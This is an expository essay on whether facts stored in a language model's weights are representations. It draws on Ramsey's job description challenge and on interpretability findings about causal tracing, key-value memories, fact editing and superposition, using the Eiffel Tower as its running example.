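# Whether facts stored in a neural network's weights are represented there

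## What a state must do to count as a representation

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates which word is likely to come next. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a typical model produces "Paris". Its programmers didn't write a table of landmarks and cities for it to look up. The answer depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers learned during training, and in that sense the weights store the fact. To represent the fact, they must also be about something and be able to be right or wrong about it, as a map or a sentence can. The weights may only be parts of a mechanism that leads from one string of words to another, and such parts can help produce correct results without being about anything.

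Philosophers of cognitive science have argued for decades about what separates representations from the other working parts of a system. They have mostly focused on brains, but they have also argued about simple artificial networks, so their arguments apply fairly easily to language models.

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number that can change with every new input. Each connection has a weight, which scales the signal passing along it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the usual rule for the influence of one unit, i, on another, u:

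influence of i on u = (activation of i) × (weight of the connection from i to u)

A unit adds up the influences reaching it, and a function turns the total into the unit's activation. If that function is a threshold at 0.65, a total of 0.7 switches the unit fully on and a total of 0.2 leaves it off. In a forward pass, activity spreads in this way from the input units through successive layers to the output. For a language model, the input encodes the text so far and the output is a score for every possible next word.

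Even a toy network with 100 input units, each connected to 100 output units, has 10,000 weights, far too many to set by hand. Training automates the job. The network starts with random weights and receives an example, and a learning rule compares its output with the desired one. In the simplest version, the delta rule, each weight changes by this amount:

change = learning rate × (desired activation of u − actual activation of u) × (activation of i)

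Suppose the output unit for "Paris" should have an activation of 1 but reaches only 0.2, the input unit is fully active, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weight between the two units then rises by 0.08, so "Paris" scores slightly higher the next time the same input arrives. Backpropagation extends the method to networks with intermediate layers by calculating how much each intermediate unit contributed to the error. For a language model, the desired output is the word that came next in the training text. Training on many sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris therefore produces weights that favour "Paris", although nobody wrote the fact into a particular location.

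After training, a network's weights normally stay the same, while its activations change with the input. The distinction matters because much of the evidence about what models represent concerns activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a network whose internal activity tracks the state of the board during a game of Othello. When researchers altered that activity, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. The paper contrasts this changing record with a stored fact about Michael Jordan, where training fixes the connection between features.

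*Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses the Eiffel Tower as its running example and lists the internal features that disappear when a model is edited to place the tower in Rome instead of Paris. The passages that activate these features most strongly include mentions of the Louvre, the Grand Palais and a Paris cemetery. This is evidence about what happens while a model answers, but it leaves open how to describe the weights that produce this activity.

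### Vehicle and content

Any claim that something is a representation relies on a distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, as ink carries a sentence. The content is what the representation is about, and it determines when the representation is accurate. The philosopher Frances Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the distinction with a machine that adds. Physical states that stand for 2 and 3 cause a state that stands for 5. Only the physical states are causes and effects. An interpretation assigns a number to each state, and the machine counts as an adder because the number assigned to the output is always the sum of the numbers assigned to the inputs.

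In the Eiffel Tower case, the candidate vehicle is some set of weights, and the candidate content is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If someone moved the tower to Rome, the weights would stay the same, and if they do have that content, they would then be inaccurate. Calling the weights a vehicle does not commit anyone to their having content, because, as Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation*, theorists use the word for potential carriers of content, which they usually identify by their effects on later processing. It does presuppose that someone can pick out the weights behind this one fact, and whether anyone can is an empirical matter.

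### The job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argued that scientists of the mind apply the notion of representation far too freely. He attributed much of this to their confusing two questions. The first is what gives a representation its content, for example why it is about Paris rather than Lyon. The second is what makes a state function as a representation at all. Ramsey calls answering the second question the job description challenge.

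A good theory of content does not necessarily settle whether a state is a representation at all. Such theories typically choose some relation, perhaps causation, correlation or similarity, and hold that a representation is about whatever stands in that relation to it. But these relations are very common. The rings in a tree stump correlate with the tree's age, and a botanist can use them to work it out. Nothing in the tree reads them, as Martínez points out, so they represent nothing to the tree. People can also assign content by agreement, for example by deciding that a mug stands for Napoleon, without changing how the mug works. An engineer who inspects a network's weights and correctly predicts the answer "Paris" may be in the botanist's position. The weights would then carry information for the engineer, but it would remain open whether they represent anything within the network.

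Ramsey also requires that a state's content matter to what the state does. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, sets out the requirement in three parts. The state must have content of its own, not content borrowed from an interpreter; it must interact causally with other states; and its content must be relevant to how the system works, or to the best explanation of how it works. Ramsey's argument relies mostly on the last part. An opera singer's voice can shatter a glass while she sings meaningful words, but their meaning has nothing to do with the shattering. A state in a network could likewise have both content and effects, with no connection between them.

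Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, adds that some accounts philosophers treat as competitors may be complementary, because one concerns how a state functions as a representation and another concerns its content. So an account that fails to show that weights function as representations might still be the right account of their content if they do function that way.

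Zina Ward's *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026) takes from Ramsey two constraints on any account of what makes a state a representation. One, the Pre-Theoretic Constraint, is that the account should fit the things people ordinarily call representations, such as maps, books, memories and the positions of compass needles. This matters because calling a brain state a representation leads people to expect certain things of it, just as calling an organ a pump does. A scientific notion may differ from the everyday one in places, but if the two had nothing in common, the label would mislead.

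Ward notes that everyday representations usually have a reader, such as a traveller who consults a map and understands it, but brains and networks have no such reader inside them. A satisfactory account of representation therefore has to explain how something can function as a representation without an inner reader, whose own understanding would also need explaining.

Ward's other condition, the Goldilocks Constraint, is that the standard should be neither too weak nor too strict. A standard that is too weak counts nearly everything as a representation, which makes the claim that minds work by representing trivial, while one that is too strict excludes states that scientists have good reason to treat as representations. Ramsey worries more about standards that are too weak. His example is the immune system, which responds reliably to infections, though few people would say it has the job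 of representing them.

According to Ward, philosophers mostly agree that a representation stands in for something else, but they have no settled account of what standing in involves. In practice they often argue by analogy. As Marco Facchin explains in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, if a state works much like a map or a scale model, that is a reason to say it functions as a representation. By the same reasoning, a component that works like a battery does not become a representation just because someone describes it as representing how much longer the device will run.

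### The firing pin

The best-known negative verdict concerns the firing pin of a gun. When a shooter pulls the trigger, the pin moves forward and strikes the cartridge. Its position is informative, as Facchin spells out in terms of probability:

P(trigger pulled | pin touching the cartridge) > P(trigger pulled)

As an illustration, the chance that someone has just pulled the trigger might be one in a thousand at a random moment, but 99 in 100 for an observer who finds the pin against the cartridge. The pin is also causally necessary for the gun to fire, and gunmakers include it so that its movement will depend on the trigger. Even so, a gun is not a representational system. An engineer can explain every shot by describing how the parts push one another, and adding that the pin represents the trigger does not improve the explanation.

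Ramsey calls such a state a causal mediator, meaning that it passes an effect along but represents nothing. Facchin says the same of the metal strip in a thermostat and the light-sensitive cell in a smoke detector, arguing that if these counted as representations, so would almost anything that reliably responds to its surroundings. The notion of representation would then no longer pick out anything distinctively psychological, and it would add nothing to an ordinary mechanical description.

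If researchers change a few weights and the model stops answering "Paris", they have shown that those weights contribute to the answer, but not that they represent the fact. Removing a gun's firing pin also stops the gun from firing, even though the pin is only a causal mediator between the trigger and the shot. Showing that the weights carry information about Paris would not be enough either, because the pin carries information about the trigger.

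A further condition is needed to distinguish a map from a firing pin, and many philosophers propose independence from the immediate stimulus, a strategy that *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* calls decoupling and describes as popular. A traveller can use a map to plan a route through a city that is out of sight, whereas a firing pin has no comparable use when nobody is pulling the trigger.

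### Disputes over the challenge

Robert Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, objects to the authority that Ramsey's challenge gives to the everyday notion of representation. On his view, a representation is a theoretical posit that scientists introduce to explain data. They may specify its properties and then see whether the resulting theory succeeds, even if the posit lacks some feature people associate with the word. Rupert grants that there must be some principled link to ordinary usage, since otherwise anything could be called a representation, but he thinks the history of science offers no formula for how close that link must be.

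Rupert also argues against the inference that a relation found everywhere cannot make anything a representation. Electrostatic forces are everywhere too, and they help to drive the transcription of DNA. By the same reasoning, the constructs of molecular biology would explain nothing in their own right, which is absurd. Ramsey replied, in correspondence that Rupert reports, that his worry had always been about what correlation does rather than how common it is. In his view, correlation does the same thing in a brain as in a thermostat, which is to mediate between causes and effects.

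Rupert replies that a detector in a mind does more than mediate if it meets three conditions. It must belong to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour. It must help guide behaviour concerning the thing it tracks, as when a unit that responds to John helps produce "Hi, John". And it must have acquired this role in a way that depends on distinctively cognitive kinds of processing, which Rupert says include backpropagation of error.

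That makes Rupert's standard much easier for language models to meet than Ramsey's. He counts language use among the behaviour that cognitive science sets out to explain, and backpropagation sets the values of a model's weights. But his argument concerns units that become active when the thing they track is present, and weights do not become active. Extending the argument to weights would require showing that particular weights contribute in the right way to behaviour about the Eiffel Tower. Rupert's case seems strong against the idea that a common ingredient can never help to make a representation. It does not remove the need for a job description, and his three conditions amount to such a description, though one based less on maps and compass needles.

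Sprevak agrees that the firing pin shows that a state can satisfy a sophisticated theory of content without being a representation, but he denies that states of that type can never be representations. A cell that responds to edges may belong to a wider model of the scene, and its activity may help explain why an animal deals successfully with real edges. The pin lacks that wider role, but nothing in the receptor idea prevents other states from having it.

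Egan departs further from the traditional view, holding that vehicles are real parts of a mechanism but that contents belong to a gloss theorists add to connect the mechanism with the ability they want to explain. Ramsey counts it against a theory if representations turn out to be mere causal relays. Egan replies that any successful reduction will look like that, just as biochemistry can seem to have left out life. Her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* defends her combination of views about vehicles and contents at length, though Caitlin Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two "uneasy bedfellows". If Egan is right, whether weights represent a fact depends partly on what someone is trying to explain about the model, and there may be no deeper answer.

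Zoe Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, argues that recording a neuron's activity does not establish that the activity is representational. Establishing that requires criteria and a well-supported theory. She is replying to some philosophers who hold that neuroscientists already observe representations in the laboratory. Her point also applies to artificial networks, where researchers with access to a model can read every weight exactly without settling whether the weights represent facts.

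Scientists have not agreed on the criteria. A discussion published by The Transmitter (2025) took up a finding by Luis Favela and Edouard Machery that scientists use "representation" in a confused and unclear way. Favela and Machery later suggested that this looseness might be acceptable, and might even help people communicate across disciplines. That may be reasonable for everyday laboratory work, but looseness is more of a problem when a claim depends entirely on what the word means, as with the claim that a model's weights represent the location of the Eiffel Tower.

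### Four questions about weights

The challenge raises three questions about the weights that produce the answer "Paris". The first is whether they indicate the fact, as a detector indicates what sets it off. Fred Dretske's theory, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating, is the main attempt to explain representation in terms of indication. The second is whether the weights resemble what they store, as a map's layout resembles a city's. The third is whether anything in the network uses them as representations, so that its success depends on their accuracy. Ward's account of directive states, which shape what a system does, offers one test for this kind of use.

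The weights may instead only ground dispositions. In that case the model tends to answer "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, but no separate item in it states the fact. Ramsey denies that such tacit information amounts to representation. These dispositions may be subtler than a count of right answers would suggest. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined facts that a model had been trained on through repeated statements but, after later training, could no longer give in answer to any test question. A sentence stating such a fact still kept about 69% of the boost in log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it) that the original training had produced. Much of the effect of training therefore remained after the model stopped giving the answer, although a raised probability for a sentence is itself a kind of disposition.

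## How weights store and return a fact

Most large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers worked out roughly how a transformer gets from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Paris". They mostly studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small and old by today's standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports much of this account but makes it harder to say which weights hold the fact.

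### From the prompt to the answer

A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector (a list of numbers) in an embedding table. Training sets the numbers in this table, so they are weights too. Each layer then adds two more vectors to the one at each position in the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, express this as a running sum:

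vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward part, which many papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model scores every word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final position's vector with that word's stored vector, then converts the scores into probabilities. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so "Paris" scores highly when the final vector points in much the same direction as its stored vector.

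The information that links the tower to Paris enters somewhere between these steps. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they call causal tracing to find where. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its original value. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right word by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward layers, whose contribution at that position peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

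In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the corresponding position is the end of "Tower", where the model has first processed the whole name. Geva and colleagues (2023) converted the vector at the subject's last token into a list of its 50 most probable words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half the words on such lists also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the output of the early feed-forward layers reduced that share by about 88%, whereas cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. These results suggest that the vector for the tower picks up many attributes, including Paris, before the model has determined which one is needed to complete the prompt.

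The words "is in" determine which attribute the model retrieves. Information from these words reaches the final position first, and attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) then extract the matching attribute from the subject. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In GPT-2, the top word in at least one attention layer's output matched the model's eventual answer for 68.2% of the prompts. In 30.2% of these cases, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head did more than copy, because its own weights linked the subject to the answer. So even the early account placed facts in two kinds of weights.

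### What newer studies changed

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated this kind of test on 17 models. In the GPT and Llama families, early feed-forward layers again mattered most. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. The evidence for this difference is a little uneven, because restoring the attention layers had a large effect, but corrupting those layers after restoring the states around them did little harm. The researchers could reconcile the two results only after they blocked the layers' output completely.

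Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how many layers a model needs to recall a single fact. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only some layers process the vector for Merkel, and filled the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it didn't need the skipped layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the attribute was usually complete by the early to middle layers, as older studies had found. But producing it took several layers, often with gaps between them, and the model failed to recall the fact if any one of them was removed. For most facts, at least one alternative set of layers could also produce the attribute, usually a longer and deeper set.

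This undermines a conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any one of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well. But it doesn't show that every necessary layer contains part of the fact. As Hochman and colleagues allow, some layers may only put the vector into a form that a later layer can use.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. In Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, the title states the hypothesis. A key is an input pattern that triggers a stored association, and a value is the output pattern that the weights then write. With x as the input vector, and leaving out some constants, the layer computes

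output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Each term belongs to one unit inside the layer. The unit's incoming weights form the key k, and their dot product with the input measures how well the two match. The function f usually removes or shrinks weak matches. The unit's outgoing weights form the value v, which the layer adds to the running total in proportion to the match.

The 2020 study tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 such units per layer. For each of 160 sampled keys, the researchers collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best, and human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and another to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top word matched the next word of its key's best training example only about 3.5%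 of the time, which is far above the chance rate of 0.0004% but low for reading facts from individual values. A typical input also activated hundreds of units per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from that of every individual value. A layer's top word can therefore be "Paris" even if no single unit in the layer has "Paris" as its own top word.

Newer work still uses the key-value formula. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these units with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that researchers train to break a model's activations into understandable features, and finds the units nearly as easy to interpret.

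The best evidence for a specialised unit comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), in which Yona, Barzilay and colleagues searched for units that respond consistently to one person or place across different prompts. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top candidates for 200 well-known subjects lay in the first six layers. Reversing and amplifying the activation of the Barack Obama unit cut a normalised score for recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump was still 0.996. Of the 200 units, 131 passed a similar test. The researchers also replaced names with "X" and switched on the matching unit. On questions the model could answer when given the real name, the right answer was then among its top five words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a unit for someone else.

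These units also respond to misspellings, acronyms and names in other languages, so they seem to track the subject rather than a particular string of letters. But each unit gives access to many facts about its subject, and the causal evidence was weaker in the six other models. The clearest results come from a Qwen model, which is odd because Choe and colleagues found attention more important than feed-forward layers in that family. Both findings could be true if early attention assembles the name that the unit then responds to, but neither study tests this.

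### The arithmetic of an associative memory

A simpler kind of memory shows what happens when facts share weights. A matrix is a grid of weights that turns one vector into another, each entry of the output being the dot product of one row with the input. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) calls the use of a matrix as an associative memory a foundational idea in neural networks, and Meng and colleagues trace it to work by Kohonen and Anderson in 1972. To store a set of facts, multiply each value by its key, written as a row, and add up the resulting grids:

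W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

The small T marks a vector written as a row. Suppose the memory holds two facts:

| Landmark | Key | City | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | Paris | (1, 0) |
| Brandenburg Gate | (0.6, 0.8) | Berlin | (0, 1) |

The Eiffel Tower fact contributes a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The Brandenburg Gate fact contributes one with rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum, W, has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Presenting the Eiffel key gives

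W × (1, 0) = (1, 0.6)

The answer is Paris plus 0.6 of Berlin. The Berlin part is interference, and its size equals the dot product of the two keys, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes the general case, in which a query returns a blend of all the stored values, each weighted by how closely its key resembles the query. Recall would be perfect if the keys had length 1 and were at right angles to one another.

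A feed-forward layer can use its function f to reduce interference. Suppose one unit has the Eiffel key and another the Brandenburg key, and f subtracts 0.7 from each match and sets any negative result to zero. The Eiffel input matches the two keys by 1 and 0.6, which become 0.3 and 0. The output is (0.3, 0), a weaker signal for Paris with no interference. This method requires a separate unit for each fact.

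Choosing different weights can also remove the error. A matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) returns exactly the right city for both landmarks. This works because there are only two facts, and a third landmark would usually bring some error back. The example shows that quite different weights can store the same two facts.

Now move the tower to Berlin. The Eiffel key should return (0, 1) but returns (1, 0.6), so the error in the value is (−1, 0.4). Adding this error times the Eiffel key would correct the answer, but it would also disturb the Brandenburg Gate. Meng and colleagues, who use the method to edit facts in real models, avoid most of the disturbance by multiplying the error by a different row:

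new W = W + (error in the value) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the key of the fact to be changed, and C is the sum of each stored key times its own transpose. (The full formula also divides by the dot product of C⁻¹k with k, which is 1 in this case.) The row comes out as (1, −0.75). Its dot product with the Eiffel key is 1 and with the Brandenburg key is 0, so the change affects only the tower. The grid to add has rows (−1, 0.75) and (0.4, −0.3), which makes the new W

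(0, 0.75)
(1, 0.5)

The Eiffel key now returns (0, 1), which is Berlin with no interference. The Brandenburg key still returns (0.6, 1). Its 0.6 of Paris is an old flaw that the edit left in place, even though no landmark in the memory is in Paris any more. Mathematicians call this edit a rank-one update because the added grid is a single column times a single row. It changed all four weights to change one fact.

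This kind of storage, in which each weight contributes to many items, is called superposition. Two landmarks in two dimensions interfere badly, but real models use vectors with thousands of entries, so a vast number of keys can be nearly at right angles to each other. This reduces interference but does not eliminate it.

Training a language model adds up grids much like these. The delta rule changes each weight by an error times an input activation, so every training step adds a column of errors times a row of inputs. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) extends the point to any linear layer trained by gradient descent, and Gershman and colleagues give the result as a formula: the layer behaves exactly like its starting weights plus a key-value memory of its training inputs. The keys are past inputs, but the values are past error signals, so once a model predicts "Paris" confidently,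 further sentences about the tower add very little. The weights retain the sum of many corrections, some of them from sentences about other things, and no single term in that sum needs to specify where the tower is.

### Facts in the embedding table

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose that a subject's vector may combine all its attributes, and that the feed-forward layer may only select the requested attribute rather than store the facts. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 facts per subject. Vectors with 128 entries were enough for perfect recall of all 16 facts when training could adjust the embedding table, but the network needed 512 entries when the researchers fixed the table at random values.

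They then froze a trained network, invented a new set of facts and wrote those facts into the subjects' vectors. The feed-forward layer retrieved many of them without further training, so in these networks the layer wasn't a list of particular facts. The networks' errors were consistent with this. When the vectors were too small to hold everything, about four in five errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, such as giving a person's occupation when asked for their birthplace.

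The evidence is weaker for large pretrained models. Ravfogel and colleagues could decode attributes from the subject's vector in five such models, but they didn't intervene to test whether the models use the vector this way. Decoding worked best roughly 50 to 80% of the way through the layers, and less well at the embedding table. "Eiffel Tower" is more than one token, so it has no row of its own in that table, and the layers have to build its vector. The geometric account may therefore describe the result of the enrichment that Geva and colleagues observed in 2023, without identifying the weights that produce it.

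### How much a weight can hold

Some of the clearest capacity measurements use random data, which a model can only memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the weights and a few other trained numbers). Models in the GPT family memorised at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision held no additional data. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter for invented biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines such results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

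Picking out one city from 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing which city a landmark is in would take the capacity of five parameters, though because of superposition it need not be stored in any particular five. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much.

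If each fact takes a fixed number of bits to store, the number of parameters a model needs should grow in proportion to the number of facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows how to build a feed-forward network that comes close to the theoretical minimum storage for suitable data, using an amount proportional to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), studies consistently find that the storage trained models need also grows no faster than the minimum.

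Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, report what looks like a far higher capacity. They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could perfectly memorise sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts in up to 40,000 passes through the data. The necessary width (the number of entries in each vector) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each fixed increase in width multiplied the number of facts the network could store. But their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which grew with the set of facts. Random facts cannot be compressed, and the rest of the network was too small to hold them all, so at the larger sizes much of the information must have been in the table. The result is evidence against the idea that facts always sit in feed-forward layers, but it doesn't show that weights can hold unlimited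 information.

Basareh and colleagues also found that models need less capacity when facts follow rules. For a symmetric relation such as "borders", a model can learn the rule instead of storing each direction separately, so two facts may depend on the same stored item.

### Memorised facts and general skills

A model can produce a correct sentence because it has memorised it or because it has learned something more general. For example, a model that can do arithmetic may give the value of 2¹⁰⁰ without having stored it. Morris and colleagues use compression to distinguish the two cases. They measure how much a trained model shortens the description of a piece of data, beyond what knowledge of the general pattern would allow. For ordinary text, they use a larger model trained on more data to approximate the general pattern. By this measure, the Eiffel Tower's location would hardly count as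 memorised, because the larger model would also predict "Paris". The method is therefore well suited to finding what is peculiar to one model's training data, but not to finding facts in general.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) examines the weights directly. Loss measures a model's prediction error, and curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction, which usually means changing many weights at once. A change that spoils one memorised sentence greatly increases the loss on that sentence but barely affects the average over all text, while a change that damages grammar increases the loss almost everywhere. Averaged over many examples, the loss is therefore flatter in directions that serve memorisation than in those that serve general skills. Removing the flat directions made models recite less of their training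 text.

It also harmed factual recall, which suggests that facts depend on some of the same directions as memorised text. But it harmed arithmetic too, which few people would call a store of isolated facts. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) follows up the finding with a simplified mathematical model. So far, curvature separates broad kinds of ability, but it gives no way to separate individual facts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower from one about the Brandenburg Gate.

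### Candidate vehicles

Anyone who claims that the weights represent the tower's location has to specify which weights are the vehicle. The smallest candidate is a single weight. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealised network in which one weight connects a unit for Michael Jordan to a unit for basketball players. Beckmann acknowledges that real units usually take part in many features, and replies that the association then holds between patterns of activation rather than single units. That seems right, but then the vehicle is no longer a single weight. In the landmark example, the 1 in the top left corner of W looks like a link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris, yet moving the tower changed the other three weights as well.

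One unit's incoming weights are a more natural candidate, since they determine what the unit responds to. Before the edit, the Berlin unit's incoming weights were (0.6, 0.8), exactly the key for the Brandenburg Gate. Afterwards they were (1, 0.5), which matches neither landmark's key, though the unit responds fully to both. Incoming weights also don't specify what the unit writes. A key-value component includes both what is responded to and what is written. It can be a unit with its incoming and outgoing weights, like the Obama unit, or one product in the sum that makes up W.

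Products of this second kind are hard to recover from the finished matrix. The original W is the sum of the two landmark facts, but it is also the sum of two different associations, one from the key (1, 0) to the value (1, 0.6) and the other from (0, 1) to (0, 0.8). Beckmann makes the related point that any matrix multiplication can be described as combining many inputs or as recalling stored outputs, and that the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either description. To say which facts W stores, someone has to know which keys the rest of the network supplies.

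A whole matrix avoids this problem, but it holds many facts at once, and the findings of Hochman and colleagues suggest that one matrix is often not enough to recall even one of them. The whole network contains everything needed for the answer, but it is the same vehicle for every fact the model can recall, so it cannot explain why a particular change affects the fact about the tower and not the one about the gate.

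Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, suggests choosing by causal role instead of size. Following the philosopher Martin Davies, Budding looks for a causal common factor, a single mechanism that mediates all the transitions from input to output that share a pattern. For example, one mechanism would produce "Paris" from "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and every similar prompt. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would give the same answers without a common factor. A causal common factor could be a few weights or a path through several layers. The backup paths that Hochman and colleagues found complicate this, because a fact with two sufficient paths may have two causal common factors. However, the models seem to use the shorter path when nobody intervenes on them.

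## Whether one stored fact can be picked out in the weights

If the weights contain a causal common factor for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it would make a good vehicle for that fact. In the 1990s William Ramsey argued that a trained network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so no part of them is specific to one fact. If he is right, the fact about the Eiffel Tower has no vehicle of its own, and the question of whether its vehicle functions as a representation does not arise.

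### Ramsey's argument from superposition

Ramsey's 1997 paper *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* is about connectionist models, which are neural networks used to model the mind. O'Brien and Opie quote its central passage on weights in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?* (2005).

If weights represent anything, they presumably represent the system's long-term knowledge. A classical program, which applies explicit rules to symbols, stores its long-term knowledge as rules. So Ramsey begins by asking whether calling weights representations explains as much as calling those rules representations.

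In a classical program, labeling a structure with the fact it stores explains much of what the program does, because separate structures hold the commands for separate stages of the computation. Suppose a travel program has one line for the Eiffel Tower and another for the Brandenburg Gate. An engineer can say that the program printed "Paris" because it read the first line, and that the second line played no part.

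Ramsey holds that no particular weight in a trained network encodes a particular command or governs a particular step at any level of analysis, though some weights may contribute more than others to a given answer. On his view, all the network's know-how is superimposed on all its weights, so saying that they represent the tower's location adds nothing to an account of how the network multiplies and adds numbers. He finds no other reason to call the weights representations, and he recommends treating such networks as dynamical systems, whose states change over time according to some law.

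The inference from single weights to weights in general seems hasty, because a pattern across many weights could encode something even if no single weight does, much as a computer stores a sentence across many transistors. O'Brien and Opie look for such patterns in groups of weights that resemble what the network has learned about. But Ramsey can fairly ask which pattern corresponds to which fact, and in 1997 nobody had a good way to find out.

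Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, complained that enthusiasts for neural networks said a lot about representation without saying what they meant by it. He asked when in training a network begins to represent a pattern, whether it can do so by degrees, and when it would misrepresent one. Superposition makes the first question especially hard to answer for facts. Each training step changes many weights slightly, so there may be no single moment when the tower's location enters the network.

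### Networks without separate beliefs

Ramsey had used superposition in an earlier paper about beliefs, *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), written with Stich and Garon. They argued that if a certain kind of neural network turns out to be the right model of human memory, then people have no beliefs, at least as common sense conceives of them. They took no position on whether such networks are the right model.

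On their account, the common-sense view is that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have content and help to cause other beliefs and behaviour. They call this cluster of claims propositional modularity. Beliefs are discrete partly because people can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. One belief can also affect what a person thinks or does while another has no effect. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and on the common-sense view there is a fact about which one he actually used.

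Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, to show what a memory without these features would look like. It had 16 input units, four intermediate units and one output unit, with 68 weights in total. They coded sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" as strings of zeros and ones, and trained the network on 16 of them until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

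In Network A, many weights contribute to each verdict, and each weight bears on many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular verdict. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from Network A's, but the researchers could not identify any of these differences as the added fact. Indefinitely many other networks would also store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues argue that these networks would have nothing in common that a theory of weights and units could describe.

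The comparison between A and B is weaker than it looks, because separate training runs can end with very different weights even when the task is the same. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks to sort colours, starting each from different weights, and the correlations across all 190 pairs of finished networks scattered around zero. If A and B also started from different weights, they would probably have differed widely without the extra sentence. A better test would be to try to change one fact in a single trained network.

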